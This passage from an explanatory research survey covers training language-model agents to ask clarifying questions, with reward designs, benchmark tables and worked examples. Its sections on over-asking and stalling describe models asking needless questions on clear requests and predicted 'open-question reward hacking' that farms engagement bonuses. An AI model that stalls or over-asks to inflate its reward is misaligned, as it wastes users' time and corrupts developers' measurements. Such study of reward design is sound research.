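Kong and colleagues also trained models with information as the only reward. Qwen3-4B's average score fell from 0.326 to 0.319, compared with 0.481 for the full InfoPO method. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.267 to 0.312, compared with 0.455 for the full method. Search agents trained only on IGPO's information gains did much better, scoring slightly above ordinary GRPO. The tasks were different, but the contrast makes sense because IGPO measures information about the correct answer, while InfoPO measures any influence on the next message.

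With the task reward and the gate in place, InfoPO mostly rewarded sensible questions. Of the 10% of turns with the highest gains, 58.8% were questions about a specific detail the task required and 12.4% were generic open questions. Longer replies earned only slightly more. When Kong and colleagues removed the gate, generic questions became much more common and conversations got longer. With the full version, the model took more turns on the shorter tasks early in training and fewer later. The gains on these tasks also became concentrated in the opening turns, which suggests the model had learned to ask first and then act.

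Kong and colleagues also prove that a model can't succeed reliably without enough information. If there are $M$ equally likely intents and the model is to fail at most a share $\delta$ of the time, the expected gains must total at least

$$\log M - h(\delta) - \delta \log(M-1),$$

where $h(\delta) = -\delta\log\delta - (1-\delta)\log(1-\delta)$. For two equally likely folders and a 95% success rate, that is about 0.49 nats. The theorem gives a minimum, and a model can collect far more than this and still delete the wrong folder.

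The proof also compares the reply with an average over all the replies the user might have given, while training compares it with the fixed text "No information found". A model may react to that text, for example by asking again. Even a reply with no information, such as "OK", can then seem informative because it doesn't trigger the same reaction. On average, the measured gain therefore equals or exceeds the true information. Kong and colleagues report that other placeholder texts gave similar results.

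Measuring belief in the correct answer removes most irrelevant information, but the logarithm still rewards some gains that don't change the model's answer. If a reply raises the probability of the right figure from 1% to 10%, the model will probably still answer wrongly, yet the gain is 2.3 nats, almost four times the gain for a rise from 50% to 90%. Clipping at 2.0 nats barely reduces the larger gain. With plain probabilities, the gains would be 0.09 and 0.40 respectively. However, when Wang, Dai and colleagues used plain probabilities instead of log-probabilities, average F1 was about a point lower for both model sizes.

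The frozen model's belief can also rise when the policy can't use the reply. Su and Healey's models often asked about ambiguous requests and then answered wrongly, and a reward based on the gain in belief would have credited many of those questions. CIGAsk and IGPO therefore both keep a reward for the final answer.

### Why training needs the correct answer

The program needs to know the correct answer to compute its probability, though only during training, since the finished model asks its questions without calculating any gains. The method works well when the answer is a short figure from a table, but not when it is a wedding speech, because thousands of different speeches would please the same user, and the probability of any one of them is a poor measure of what the model has learned. A developer could score the hidden intent instead, as Deng and colleagues do, but then the environment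 must store that intent in a form the scoring model can read. InfoPO calculates its gain without the correct answer or the hidden intent, but its results without a task reward suggest that a developer still needs some way to check the outcome.

The stored answer also has to be the one this user wants. One of IGPO's training questions was "Who is the author of *Childhood*?", and the dataset's answer was Leo Tolstoy. The agent found Nathalie Sarraute, who wrote a book with the same title and is an equally good answer to the question as written, and it received a gain of −0.81. Wang, Dai and colleagues say such ambiguous questions are the main reason IGPO did worse than GRPO on about 3.6% of test questions. Rewarding each turn makes the damage worse, because the program directly penalizes a reasonable search as well as marking the final answer wrong.

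A model that can ask which *Childhood* the user means can avoid this problem, provided the simulated user means the book that the stored answer is about. CIGAsk's bonus also needs an ambiguity label for each request, and the labels in datasets like Abg-CoQA are unreliable. Li and colleagues suggest estimating ambiguity from how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. That would save the cost of annotation, but a model's answers can also differ because it doesn't know the fact, in which case asking the user won't help.

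## Training tool-using agents that can ask the user

An agent with tools can look up information and make changes itself, so asking the user becomes one action among many, such as looking up an order, editing a file or deleting a folder. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the model asks by calling a tool named "ask_user", and the simulated user's reply comes back the way a search result would.

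An agent's other tools affect how useful a question is. A lookup may provide the answer without bothering the user, and a failed tool call may show that a question is needed. A question asked after an irreversible action is usually too late. The reward also tends to come from the final state of the environment, such as a shop's database, so a question earns credit only if it changes what the agent does.

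*Learning to Ask* (2024) sorted unclear requests to tool-using agents into four groups after annotators reviewed 1,000 real queries. Missing key information was the most common problem, at 56%. Other requests could refer to more than one thing, contained mistakes, or went beyond what the tools could do.

### One episode

This example builds on a sneaker exchange from τ-Bench, with some invented details. A customer gives her name and zip code and asks to exchange her sneakers for gray leather ones in size 10. Her hidden goal also includes settling the price difference with a gift card. The agent can look up accounts, orders and stock, exchange or return items, ask the customer a question, or end the conversation.

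| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the account | A gift card and a credit card are on file |
| 2 | Look up the order | Black synthetic sneakers, size 6, delivered |
| 3 | Look up the stock | Gray leather in size 10 is available |
| 4 | Ask which payment method to use | "The gift card, please" |
| 5 | Exchange the sneakers | The database changes |
| 6 | End the conversation | The database matches the hidden goal |

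Say a matching database earns 1, any other result earns 0, and each question costs 0.05. This episode then earns 0.95. Now suppose that half of all customers have one payment method on file and the other half have two, and that those with two are equally likely to want either. If lookups are free and an exchange is final, the average rewards are:

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.75 |
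| Asks every customer before looking anything up | 0.95 |
| Looks up the account and asks only if there are two methods | 0.975 |
| Makes the exchange and then asks | 0.70 |

The best time to ask is between the lookup and the exchange. If the shop could reverse exchanges for free, asking after the exchange would earn 0.95, because the agent could correct its mistake.

In longer tasks, a question can gradually become less useful even if the agent takes no single irreversible step. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave agents missing information at different points in their work. In one set of tasks, agents given a missing input a tenth of the way through solved every task within three attempts, while agents given it nine tenths of the way through solved 75%. By then a coding agent has chosen its files and function signatures and has to redo them. Information about the goal lost its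 value much sooner than missing inputs did.

### A separate clarifier on τ-Bench

Deng and colleagues trained a small, separate clarifier model on τ-Bench and left the agent unchanged. The clarifier can question the customer after each tool result, but its instructions rule out questions that the tools could answer. They trained it on 2,676 moments from retail conversations, sampling eight outputs at each. A training run took 7 to 12 hours on four GPUs.

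The agent's reward for a question is the gain in its own belief in the customer's true goal. In the sneaker task, asking the customer to confirm that she still wanted the gray leather pair earned −0.05, because the reply only repeated what she had said. Asking for the payment method earned 0.65. Some of that probably came from the simulated customer's wording, since she named the gift card and also restated the whole exchange in terms close to the written goal.

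If the clarifier stays silent, the conversation doesn't change and the reward is zero. Suppose nothing is missing, and six of the eight outputs are useless questions at −0.05 each while the other two are silent. The group's average is about −0.04, so silence scores above average and training reinforces it. If one of the eight is instead the payment question, its reward of 0.65 raises the average above zero, and silence scores slightly below average.

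The reward doesn't penalize interrupting the customer, so asking any question with a positive gain scores higher than not asking. It also discourages confirmations, because they bring no new information. A shop may well require a confirmation before an agent changes an order, so the agent has to handle confirmations itself.

Deng and colleagues tested the clarifier with Qwen3-8B as the agent, on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The clarifier had trained only on retail. The success rates are averages over three runs:

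| Clarifier | Retail | Airline | Average | Clarifier calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's rating of question quality | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on belief after the reply, without subtracting the earlier belief | 15.6% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on the gain in belief | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 1.3 |

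The judge rated how good a question looked in its context. Training on those ratings worked as well as training on the information reward in the retail tasks, but much worse in the airline tasks.

The version without the subtraction is puzzling because all eight outputs at a given moment share the same earlier belief, so subtracting it shouldn't change how they compare. Unless the program scored silence differently in that version, both rewards should train the same clarifier. The 5-point gap between them would then be due to chance, and it is larger than the gain from adding the best clarifier.

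### How small the gains are

With the trained clarifier, this agent solved two more retail tasks and one or two more airline tasks. The clarifier could not have helped much more, because the agent solved only 18% of tasks on average even when the customer stated the full goal at the start. Most of its failures therefore had causes other than missing information.

Deng and colleagues then paired the same clarifier with four other agents:

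| Agent | No clarifier | Trained clarifier | Retail gain (points) | Airline gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4% | 17.8% | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 21.2% | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7% | 40.0% | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 39.7% | 0.9 | 12.0 |
| GLM-4-32B | 15.0% | 16.5% | 0.9 | 2.0 |

The paper reports an average gain of 3.7 points, but the mean of the rows above is 3.4. That mean gives the 50 airline tasks as much weight as the 115 retail tasks. If every task counts equally, the gain is about 2.6 points, or four tasks out of 165. In retail, three of the five agents solved only one more task.

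All ten gains are positive, which would be unlikely if the clarifier did nothing, but they aren't independent because they come from the same clarifier and the same tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.2, an untrained Qwen3-8B clarifier reached almost the same average, 39.6%, but it asked 2.7 questions per task, compared with 0.7 for the trained one. Training reduced the number of questions more clearly than it improved the success rate.

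*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later used the same kind of reward to train a different model, Qwen3-4B, with mixed results on τ²-Bench. The success rate fell from 20.9% to 18.0% in retail, but rose from 23.8% to 25.0% for airlines and from 20.0% to 22.1% in telecom. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. But on a separate travel-planning test, the score rose from 26.7% to 43.8%.

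In one case from the failure analysis in Deng and colleagues' paper, a customer wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600", which could mean the upgrade alone or the whole trip. The agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked which the customer meant. The clarifier runs after tool calls, so it can't stop a premature one. A developer could instead run it before calls that change something. The upgrade turned out to be within budget, so a reward based only on the final state would not have penalized the agent for acting too soon.

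The other case is meant to show a success. A customer said that travel insurance was "already added but not showing", and the clarifier asked whether the reservation included it. But the agent found the answer by looking up the reservation, which it could have done without the question.

### Uncertainty about the arguments of a tool call

A tool call has named arguments, such as the item, the new color and the payment method, and the tool's description often lists the values each can take. The program can therefore calculate what is still unknown instead of estimating it from a model's wording. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, give every possible call a probability. An argument the user has specified counts as certain, and one with $n$ remaining values gives each of them a probability of $1/n$. Like the Bayesian Receptionist,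 the method then scores each question $q$ by its value of information, here the expected rise in the probability of the best call:

$$\text{EVPI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_c \pi(c \mid q, r)\Big] - \max_c \pi(c),$$

where $c$ is a possible call, $\pi$ its probability and $r$ the user's reply. EVPI stands for expected value of perfect information.

Suppose a customer hasn't said which of two colors or which of three payment methods they want. There are six possible tool calls, each with a probability of 1/6. Asking about payment leaves two calls, each with a probability of 1/2, so it raises the chance of picking the right call by 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. Asking about color leaves three calls and raises that chance by only 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, so the agent should ask about payment first.

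The method subtracts a penalty from a question's value if the agent has already asked about the same argument, and the penalty grows with each repeat. The agent stops asking when the best remaining question, after the penalty, is worth less than a set fraction of the probability of its best tool call. This threshold rises as the agent becomes surer of the right call.

The method penalizes repeated questions about the same argument but not the first, so it doesn't discourage the agent from interrupting the user once about each argument. It also treats all wrong calls as equally bad, so deleting the wrong folder counts the same as listing the wrong one. A developer could correct for this by weighting each call by the damage it would do.

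Suri and colleagues first used these calculations to choose questions without training. On ambiguous tasks, their agent covered 7% to 39% more of the requirements than the alternatives they tested, which asked 1.5 to 2.7 times as many questions. They then used the same uncertainty to weight the rewards in GRPO. On When2Call, which tests whether a model knows when to call a tool, ask a follow-up question or admit that the tools can't help, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2% for a 3B model and from 36.7% to 62.9% for a 7B model. These gains are much larger than those on τ-Bench, but When2Call tests single decisions, and an agent can make the right decision and still fail to finish a task.

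### One policy that asks and acts

Sun and colleagues train a single model, Seed-OSS-36B, both to do the work and to ask the user questions. One of their tasks is to find the functions in a code repository that need changing. A language model first makes the requests vague, except for one in 13, and the simulated user keeps the precise version. Each simulated user also has a preference about how the agent should interact, such as asking questions only at the start.

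The reward adds up the task score, a score for following the preference, and a score for how much effort the questions demand from the user:

- If all questions are low-effort, meaning that the precise request contains the answers, the session earns 0.05.
- Each question that makes the user think and then reply "I don't know" costs 0.1.
- Each question that would require the user to do extra work, such as inspecting the code, costs 0.5.

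A session that finds every function but includes one unanswerable question therefore earns 0.9 if the preference score is zero. The program then clips the total to between 0 and 1, so a session with a task score of zero can lose only the small bonuses, however many bad questions it includes. Clipping also means that the bonuses add nothing to a session with a perfect task score and no penalties.

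Giving the untrained model the ask tool did not improve its results. Training it on the task score plus extra rewards raised its task score from 38.6 to 56.3 and the share of low-effort sessions from 43.7% to 75.6%. A version trained on the task score alone scored about the same (56.8), but only 42.5% of its sessions were low-effort, so the extra rewards affected how the model interacted with the user more than how well it did the task.

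The trained model also asked at least one question on every vague coding request, up from half, and still seldom asked about precise ones. In Sun and colleagues' tests, its success rate at the full job of repairing code from precise descriptions fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%.

GPT-5-Nano, a small, cheap model, played the user in training. When four other models played the user in testing, the task score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1. A better simulated user in training may still help. *MIMESIS* trains a 9B model to play users with 13 realistic patterns of behavior. Across eight environments, agents trained with this model did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, no matter which of nine unfamiliar models played the user in testing.

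### Asking before a long research job

A deep-research agent searches the web for perhaps half an hour and then writes a report, so a misunderstanding wastes a lot of time. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) train Qwen2.5-7B to ask the user questions before the search begins. Another model then turns the conversation into a detailed request and passes it to an existing research agent.

The training data comes from 50 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, each with a detailed request and a grading rubric for the report. A language model removes the constraints from each request and keeps them as hidden intents. It derives further intents from the rubric, such as whether the user wants companies analyzed separately or compared. The researchers then arrange questions about these intents so that each follows sensibly from earlier answers, and generate 2,347 dialogue turns for training.

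The simulated user applies two rules before it replies. Both use a similarity score from a model that compares the meaning of sentences:

1. If a question's similarity to the earlier conversation is above 0.92, the simulated user flags it as repetitive.
2. If its similarity to the hidden intents is below 0.8, the simulated user flags it as irrelevant or unimportant.

Gemini 3 Pro answers questions that pass both checks, using only the hidden intents. The checks make it hard to exploit the user with "Anything else?", but a sensible question could also fail them if its wording differs too much from the stored intent.

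Training rewards a question more the closer it is to an intent that should come up at that point. It adds a bonus if the message contains only one question, and it penalizes repetitive and irrelevant questions. The reward doesn't depend on report quality. Because the number of rounds is fixed, the model learns what to ask but doesn't learn when to stop asking.

Luo and colleagues chose a limit of nine rounds after comparing several. Going from three rounds to nine raised the share of hidden intents covered from 14% to 27%, but lowered the share of questions that matched an intent from 43% to 36%. With twelve rounds, coverage barely improved and the reports got worse. With nine rounds, almost six questions per conversation match no intent, and a real user might not be willing to answer that many irrelevant questions.

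The table shows overall report scores out of 100 on 50 other DeepResearch Bench tasks, after the same removal of constraints:

| Research agent | No questions | Its own clarification module | COLLABLLM asks | IntentRL asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 39.4 | 40.7 | 41.9 | 43.7 |
| Gemini | 39.4 | – | 43.1 | 45.3 |
| OpenAI | 36.6 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 44.9 |
| Tavily | 39.4 | – | 40.4 | 42.1 |

The gains of 3 to 8 points depend partly on the test's design. The test used requests with some of their original details removed, and with the original requests the gain was only 1.6 points (45.2 to 46.8). The hidden intents also come partly from the rubric used to grade the reports, so a good question can get the simulated user to reveal a grading criterion.

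A personalization benchmark with real user profiles avoids both problems. Personalization scores on it were between 5.3 and 6.6 when the model asked nothing, and IntentRL raised them by 0.4 to 0.8 points. IntentRL scored 0.05 to 0.23 points higher than COLLABLLM.

*IntentRL* is also a disclosure by a developer, since several of its authors work at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, and it includes the simulated user's prompts and thresholds. But it describes a research system, which outperforms several baselines, including the clarification module in Alibaba's own research product. For OpenAI's agent, Luo and colleagues followed the company's developer documentation, which supplies a prompt for a separate clarifying model, and used GPT-4.1 as that model. This setup needs no special training, but neither example shows whether the companies use simulated users to train the models they sell.

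### A separate clarifier or a single policy?

A separate clarifier suits a developer who can't retrain the agent, for instance because the agent is available only through an API. The clarifier can also be small, like Deng and colleagues' 1.7B model, so training it takes little computation. But the agent isn't trained to use the answers. A single policy can learn both to ask and to use the answers, though training a 36B model takes far more computation.

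Huang and colleagues combine the two approaches and then measure what each contributes. Their method trains an agent alongside a small controller that decides whether to ask and what to ask about. During training, the program repeatedly plays out the rest of an episode from the same point and with the same hidden goal. Some continuations begin with a particular question, and others let the agent carry on as it likes. The value of question $z$ after history $h$ is

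$$g(h, z) = Q(h, z) - V(h),$$

where $Q$ is the average result after asking and $V$ is the average result when the agent carries on. The controller learns to predict this difference, and the agent learns from the same continuations.

The value of making the agent ask a question shrinks as the agent learns to ask on its own. In the sneaker example, when the customer has two payment methods, an agent that always guesses averages 0.50. Making it ask raises the average to 0.95, a gain of 0.45. Once the agent asks on its own 80% of the time, it averages 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86, so making it ask adds only 0.09.

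On the travel-planning test, Qwen3-4B's success rose as follows:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 26.7% |
| GRPO on task results | 42.3% |
| Agent and controller together, controller removed for the test | 59.5% |
| Agent and controller together, controller kept | 63.7% |

Most of the improvement remained when Huang and colleagues removed the controller after training. Across six test settings, removing it lowered performance by 0.4 to 6.1 points. In five of the six, the controller helped more by choosing which questions to try during training than by being present during testing. A developer could therefore use a separate component to train the agent and leave that component out of the finished product.

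The results also depended on the kind of value the controller predicted. When Huang and colleagues chose training questions by how informative they were, scores were 3.3 points lower for airline and 2.0 points lower for telecom than with unguided training. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

The method requires an environment that can return to an earlier point, which is hard with a live website, though easy with a copied database. The controller also has to be updated as the agent changes. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating it early in training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points. Deng and colleagues' clarifier depends less on a particular agent because its reward measures only belief in the customer's goal. It helped four agents it hadn't trained with, but that reward can't teach it which answers an agent will ignore or misuse.

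## Preventing over-asking and stalling

Developers have to reward a model for asking questions to teach it to ask, but too large a reward can lead to over-asking or stalling. A model that over-asks will ask users to clarify requests that were already clear, or ask about things that couldn't change the result. A model that stalls keeps asking questions instead of doing the task. The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the model's reward each time it asks a question.

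### When a question is worth its price

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and each question costs $\lambda$. A model whose best guess is right with probability $p$ expects to earn $2p - 1$ if it answers now. If it would be right with probability $r$ after asking, it expects $2r - 1 - \lambda$. Asking is therefore better when

$$p < r - \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a user whose reply always resolves the ambiguity ($r = 1$), the model should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. If replies are vaguer and the model is right only 80% of the time after asking ($r = 0.8$), the threshold falls to 75%.

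Khebour and Krishnaswamy use these rewards in their shopping dialogues, and their scripted user always gives the true value. A model trained with such a user learns to ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. With vaguer people, it then asks when it is between 75% and 95% sure, even though answering would earn more. At 85%, for example, answering earns 0.70 on average, while asking and trusting the reply earns 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. With only two options, a model that accounted for how unreliable the replies were would keep its own guess whatever the user said, and would lose only the 0.10 penalty for asking. But training only on exact replies gives a model no incentive to learn to discount them.

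Half of the question penalty $\lambda$ is the smallest rise in accuracy that justifies asking, so a penalty of 0.1 requires a rise of at least five percentage points. If a wrong answer loses $L$ points instead of 1, the threshold becomes $r - \lambda/(1+L)$. With the same question penalty, a rise of half a percentage point is enough when deleting the wrong folder loses 20 points. A developer who trains on both harmless and destructive tasks should therefore vary the penalty for mistakes, because no single question penalty suits both if all mistakes count the same.

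Khebour and Krishnaswamy also tested several ways of prompting their untrained model, which show how much the rule for asking matters:

| Prompted rule | Questions per case | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 79.2% | 0.584 |
| Ask only when less than 60% confident | 0.44 | 84.5% | 0.646 |
| Ask once in every case | 1.00 | 89.2% | 0.684 |
| Ask once, then continue while less than 60% confident | 1.29 | 88.1% | 0.633 |
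| Reason about the ambiguity, then decide | 1.91 | 85.5% | 0.518 |

Asking once in every case did best, even though more than two-thirds of the cases were clear. Compared with never asking, it raised accuracy by 10 points, which added 0.2 to the reward, while the penalty for asking subtracted 0.1. If the penalty had been above 0.2, never asking would have been better.

Under the 60% rule, the model never asked a question in a clear case, but it also didn't ask in 40% of the ambiguous ones. The formula gives a much higher threshold than 60% for a user who always answers exactly. A higher threshold would have added no questions in clear cases, because those list only one item, which makes the model's confidence 100%. The result might still have fallen short of the ideal, since the untrained model often asked questions that didn't resolve the ambiguity.

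The model that reasoned first averaged almost two questions per case, although 0.43 would have been enough, and it scored lower than a model that never asks. This result is less certain than the others because it differed by about three points between two identical runs.

A question can also harm users without their noticing, by making them less likely to catch errors. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment with 180 participants, people noticed the error in 50% of faulty responses when the model had asked nothing, but in 40% when it had asked clarifying questions first. They also agreed with the faulty paragraph more often after questions (66% compared with 57%). If an unnoticed error is 1 unit worse than a noticed one, the 10-point drop adds $0.1 \times (1 - r)$ to the penalty for asking. At $r = 0.8$ that is 0.02, a fifth of the penalty used above.

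### When the reward pays for asking

Some rewards include a bonus for engaging the user. Call the bonus $e$ per question. The effective price is then $\lambda - e$, and the model should ask when

$$p < r - \frac{\lambda - e}{2}.$$

As the bonus $e$ approaches the penalty $\lambda$, the model asks questions for smaller and smaller gains. Once $e$ exceeds $\lambda$, every question increases the total reward, even a useless one. Suppose $e$ is 0.15 and $\lambda$ is 0.10. A model that already knows the right answer receives a reward of 1 if it answers immediately, but 1.15 if it asks three pointless questions first. With a limit of 20 questions, it can receive 2. The best policy is then to stall by asking questions until it reaches the limit.

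Discounting later rewards can prevent stalling. If each extra turn reduces the value of the final answer by 10%, stalling increases the total reward only if the bonus exceeds the penalty by more than about 0.1.

COLLABLLM's interactivity score is a bonus of this kind, since asking questions raises it. The judge gives one of three grades, and if these are spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving up one grade adds 0.5. A question and its reply might take 50 tokens, which would lower the reward by 0.005 at the penalty rate for documents, so moving up one grade would offset the penalty for a hundred such exchanges.

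However, the bonus is capped. The judge grades the conversation as a whole, so a model that already has the top grade gains nothing from another question. But the token penalty is capped too, so once a conversation reaches that cap, further questions add no penalty.

### Over-asking in trained models

Wu and colleagues measured how COLLABLLM behaves outside its training tasks. They took the version trained on coding and gave it Abg-CoQA's questions about short stories, with no further training:

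| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 16% | 10% |
| COLLABLLM | 53% | 28% |

After training, COLLABLLM asked for clarification on many more ambiguous requests, but it directly answered only 72% of the clear ones, down from 90%. If 11.5% of requests were ambiguous, as in the full dataset, training would add about 4 clarifying questions on ambiguous requests and 16 on clear ones for every 100 requests.

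With a penalty of 0.1 per question, those 20 extra questions lower the total reward by 2 points. If the 16 on clear requests gain nothing, each of the other 4 has to raise the chance of a right answer by about 24 percentage points to offset this. A well-chosen question could plausibly do that, since asking raised the success rate by 35 points in the folder example. Wu and colleagues didn't report whether the final answers improved, so it isn't clear whether the extra questions were worthwhile.

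Over-asking has also appeared in other work. Li and colleagues' main model asked clarifying questions about 26% of clear requests, and one participant in Wu and colleagues' study complained that COLLABLLM asked for information they had already given.

### Stalling, observed and predicted

Something close to stalling occurred in two projects described earlier, though neither used an engagement bonus. Deng and colleagues' policy repeated vague questions because the simulated customer revealed too much, and one STaR-GATE model kept asking because its training data contained no examples of it finishing a task.

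Stalling caused by an engagement bonus is still a prediction. COLLABLLM would be a likely place to find it, but its conversations became shorter with training and its task scores rose. The ceiling on the judge's grade and the reward for task success may explain this.

Kong and colleagues also predicted what they call open-question reward hacking. A model could keep asking broad questions such as "Could you tell me more?" because long replies change its next message a great deal. In their method, the gate on the information reward largely prevented this.

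### Models that ask too little

Under-asking is at least as common as over-asking. The assistants trained on image descriptions stopped too early when they could choose when to stop, and in one of Khebour and Krishnaswamy's GRPO runs, the model stopped asking second questions.

Some of this under-asking may be correct behavior. Su and Healey's fine-tuned Llama reached the right answer only 28% of the time after asking. With $r = 0.28$ and a penalty of 0.1 for asking, a model should ask only when its best guess is less than 23% likely to be right. Such a model would under-ask by human labels, but asking more would lower its reward until it learned to use the replies. The problem to fix would then be its use of replies, not the size of the penalty.

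### How each control can fail

Developers have tried several ways to limit questions, and each can go wrong:

| Control | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Price per question | Khebour and Krishnaswamy | The model stops asking, or packs several questions into one |
| Limit on the number of questions | Pranav M R and colleagues | The model doesn't learn when to stop |
| Penalty for asking about clear requests | Li and colleagues | Wrong labels penalize useful questions |
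| Penalty on tokens | Wu and colleagues | A short, pointless question costs less than a full answer |
| Ties go to the direct answer | Zhang and colleagues | Any small gain is enough to justify a question |
| Simulated user who rejects vague questions | Deng and colleagues | The model doesn't learn when an open question helps |

A penalty per question is the easiest to reason about, but the developer has to define what counts as one question. If the program counts messages, "What size, color and brand do you want, and when do you need it?" gets the same penalty as "What size?" Khebour and Krishnaswamy avoid this by allowing one attribute per question. Without that limit, a developer could base the penalty on the number of details requested or the length of the user's reply, which is closer to the effort the user makes.

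A cap on the number of questions limits the harm from stalling but doesn't remove the incentive to stall. If asking a question raises the model's net reward, the model will ask as many as the cap allows. The cap can also hide the problem, because a model that asks three questions in every conversation seems to ask a reasonable number when three is the maximum.

Penalizing questions about clear requests directly discourages over-asking, but it requires reliable labels, and a stronger penalty doesn't always mean fewer questions. Li and colleagues raised both the bonus for asking about ambiguous requests and the penalty for asking about clear ones from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.5. The model asked questions on 17.5%, 26.0% and 18.8% of clear requests, respectively. The rise and fall may be due to chance, and scaling the bonus and penalty together doesn't change how likely ambiguity must be for asking to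 raise the expected reward.

Token penalties favor asking as a side effect. At COLLABLLM's rate for documents, the penalty is 0.1 for a 1,000-token draft and 0.002 for a 20-token question. A simulation that ends soon after the reply therefore underestimates the penalty for asking, because it leaves out the draft that the model still has to write.

Breaking ties in favor of answering works when scores come in large steps, as they do with three simulated users. With 100 users, a question that helps just one more of them beats the direct answer, so the rule becomes weaker as the developer simulates more users. When a judge scores each reply to several decimal places, exact ties almost never happen, so the rule rarely has any effect.

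Training the model to choose better questions may also reduce how many it asks, without a higher penalty for asking. *Asking What Matters* trained an 8B model to ask relevant, answerable questions, and it matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. The model asked all its questions in a single turn, so the result doesn't show whether it would stop at the right time in a longer conversation.

### A price that the model can read

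If the penalty for asking a question is fixed, a developer has to decide during training how much every later user will mind being interrupted. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Jonathan Berant and colleagues at Google put the penalty in the model's prompt instead, so the same model can ask freely on a desktop computer and rarely on a phone.

The model can answer, ask one clarifying question, or give several answers for different meanings. Its reward is

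$$R = \text{acc} - \alpha n - \beta w,$$

where acc is the F1 score of the final answer from 0 to 100, $n$ is the number of questions and $w$ is the number of words in the assistant's final answer. During training, the program draws $\alpha$ from 0, 2 and 20, and $\beta$ from 0.1, 0.7 and 5. It gives both numbers to the model. An $\alpha$ of 20 means that a question has to raise the score by 20 points to be worth asking, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0.4$ on the scale used above.

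Gemma 2 9B plays both the assistant and the user. For each request, the program generates 192 conversations and groups them by the actions the assistant took, such as asking and then answering. It picks the group with the highest average reward across the request's possible meanings and fine-tunes the assistant on the best conversations in that group. The fine-tuned assistant then generates new conversations, and the process repeats for three rounds in all. *Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier version of this method to teach models when to search and when to rely on memory, penalizing each search.

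Averaging keeps lucky guesses out of the training data. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings and $\alpha$ is 2. Ignoring the word penalty, a guess scores 100 with one user and 0 with the other, while asking scores 98 with both. The lucky guess is the highest-scoring single conversation, but asking averages 98 and guessing averages 50. After one round of training, Berant and colleagues measured a reward of −11.5 on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions without the grouping and 2.0 with it. On PACIFIC, the difference was only about one point.

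The program may work against this by discarding conversations with very low scores before it computes the averages. In the first round on AmbigQA, it discarded 66% of all conversations. If it discards the failed guess in the example instead of counting it as zero, guessing appears to earn 100, and the training data would favor guessing more than it should.

After training, the model followed the price. These are the shares of AmbigQA conversations in which each model asked a question:

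| Model | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted only | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted only | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash received the same explanation of the reward but asked more questions as the penalty for asking rose. Gemini 3 Flash asked fewer, but cut back less than the trained model did. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond better to a stated penalty.

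The trained model also adjusted to penalties for asking that it had not seen in training. It asked steadily less often as the penalty rose, and its rate of asking at each new penalty was between the rates at the neighboring training penalties. This supports using intermediate penalties, but is weaker evidence about penalties far above 20.

A model can learn to ask less as the penalty for asking rises more easily than it can learn which requests still need a question. Berant and colleagues estimated the best action for each request at each penalty, then compared the model's changes with the best ones when the penalty $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 20. On AmbigQA, the model made 45% of the changes it should have made, and 49% of the changes it did make were right. On PACIFIC, the figures were 62% and 58%. At the higher penalty, the model therefore dropped many questions that were still worth asking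 and kept many that weren't.

Judged by its own reward, the model over-asked by only 5 or 6 percentage points. It asked for clarification on 26% of AmbigQA's clear questions, averaged over all the penalties for asking, while the estimated best policy did so on about 20%. On PACIFIC's clear questions, the rates were about 21% for the model and 16% for the best policy. A useless question doesn't lower the reward when the penalty is zero, and some questions may improve an answer even when the request is clear.

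A low penalty for questions won't make a model ask if it hardly ever asked before training. When Berant and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on PACIFIC, where half the requests were ambiguous, it asked in only 6.3% of conversations even with no penalty. The method trains on the model's own conversations, and this model initially asked in about 3% of them, so it had few questions to learn from.

The penalty per word also matters, because if it is low and the penalty for questions is high, the model can list several answers instead of asking. It did so in 28.9% of AmbigQA conversations at the lowest penalty per word and 9.5% at the highest. A developer who only raises the penalty for questions may therefore get longer answers instead of more decisive ones. Because the model could ask only one question, the experiment can't show whether a penalty stated in the prompt prevents stalling.

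### Setting and checking the price

The following procedure combines the calculation with the failures above.

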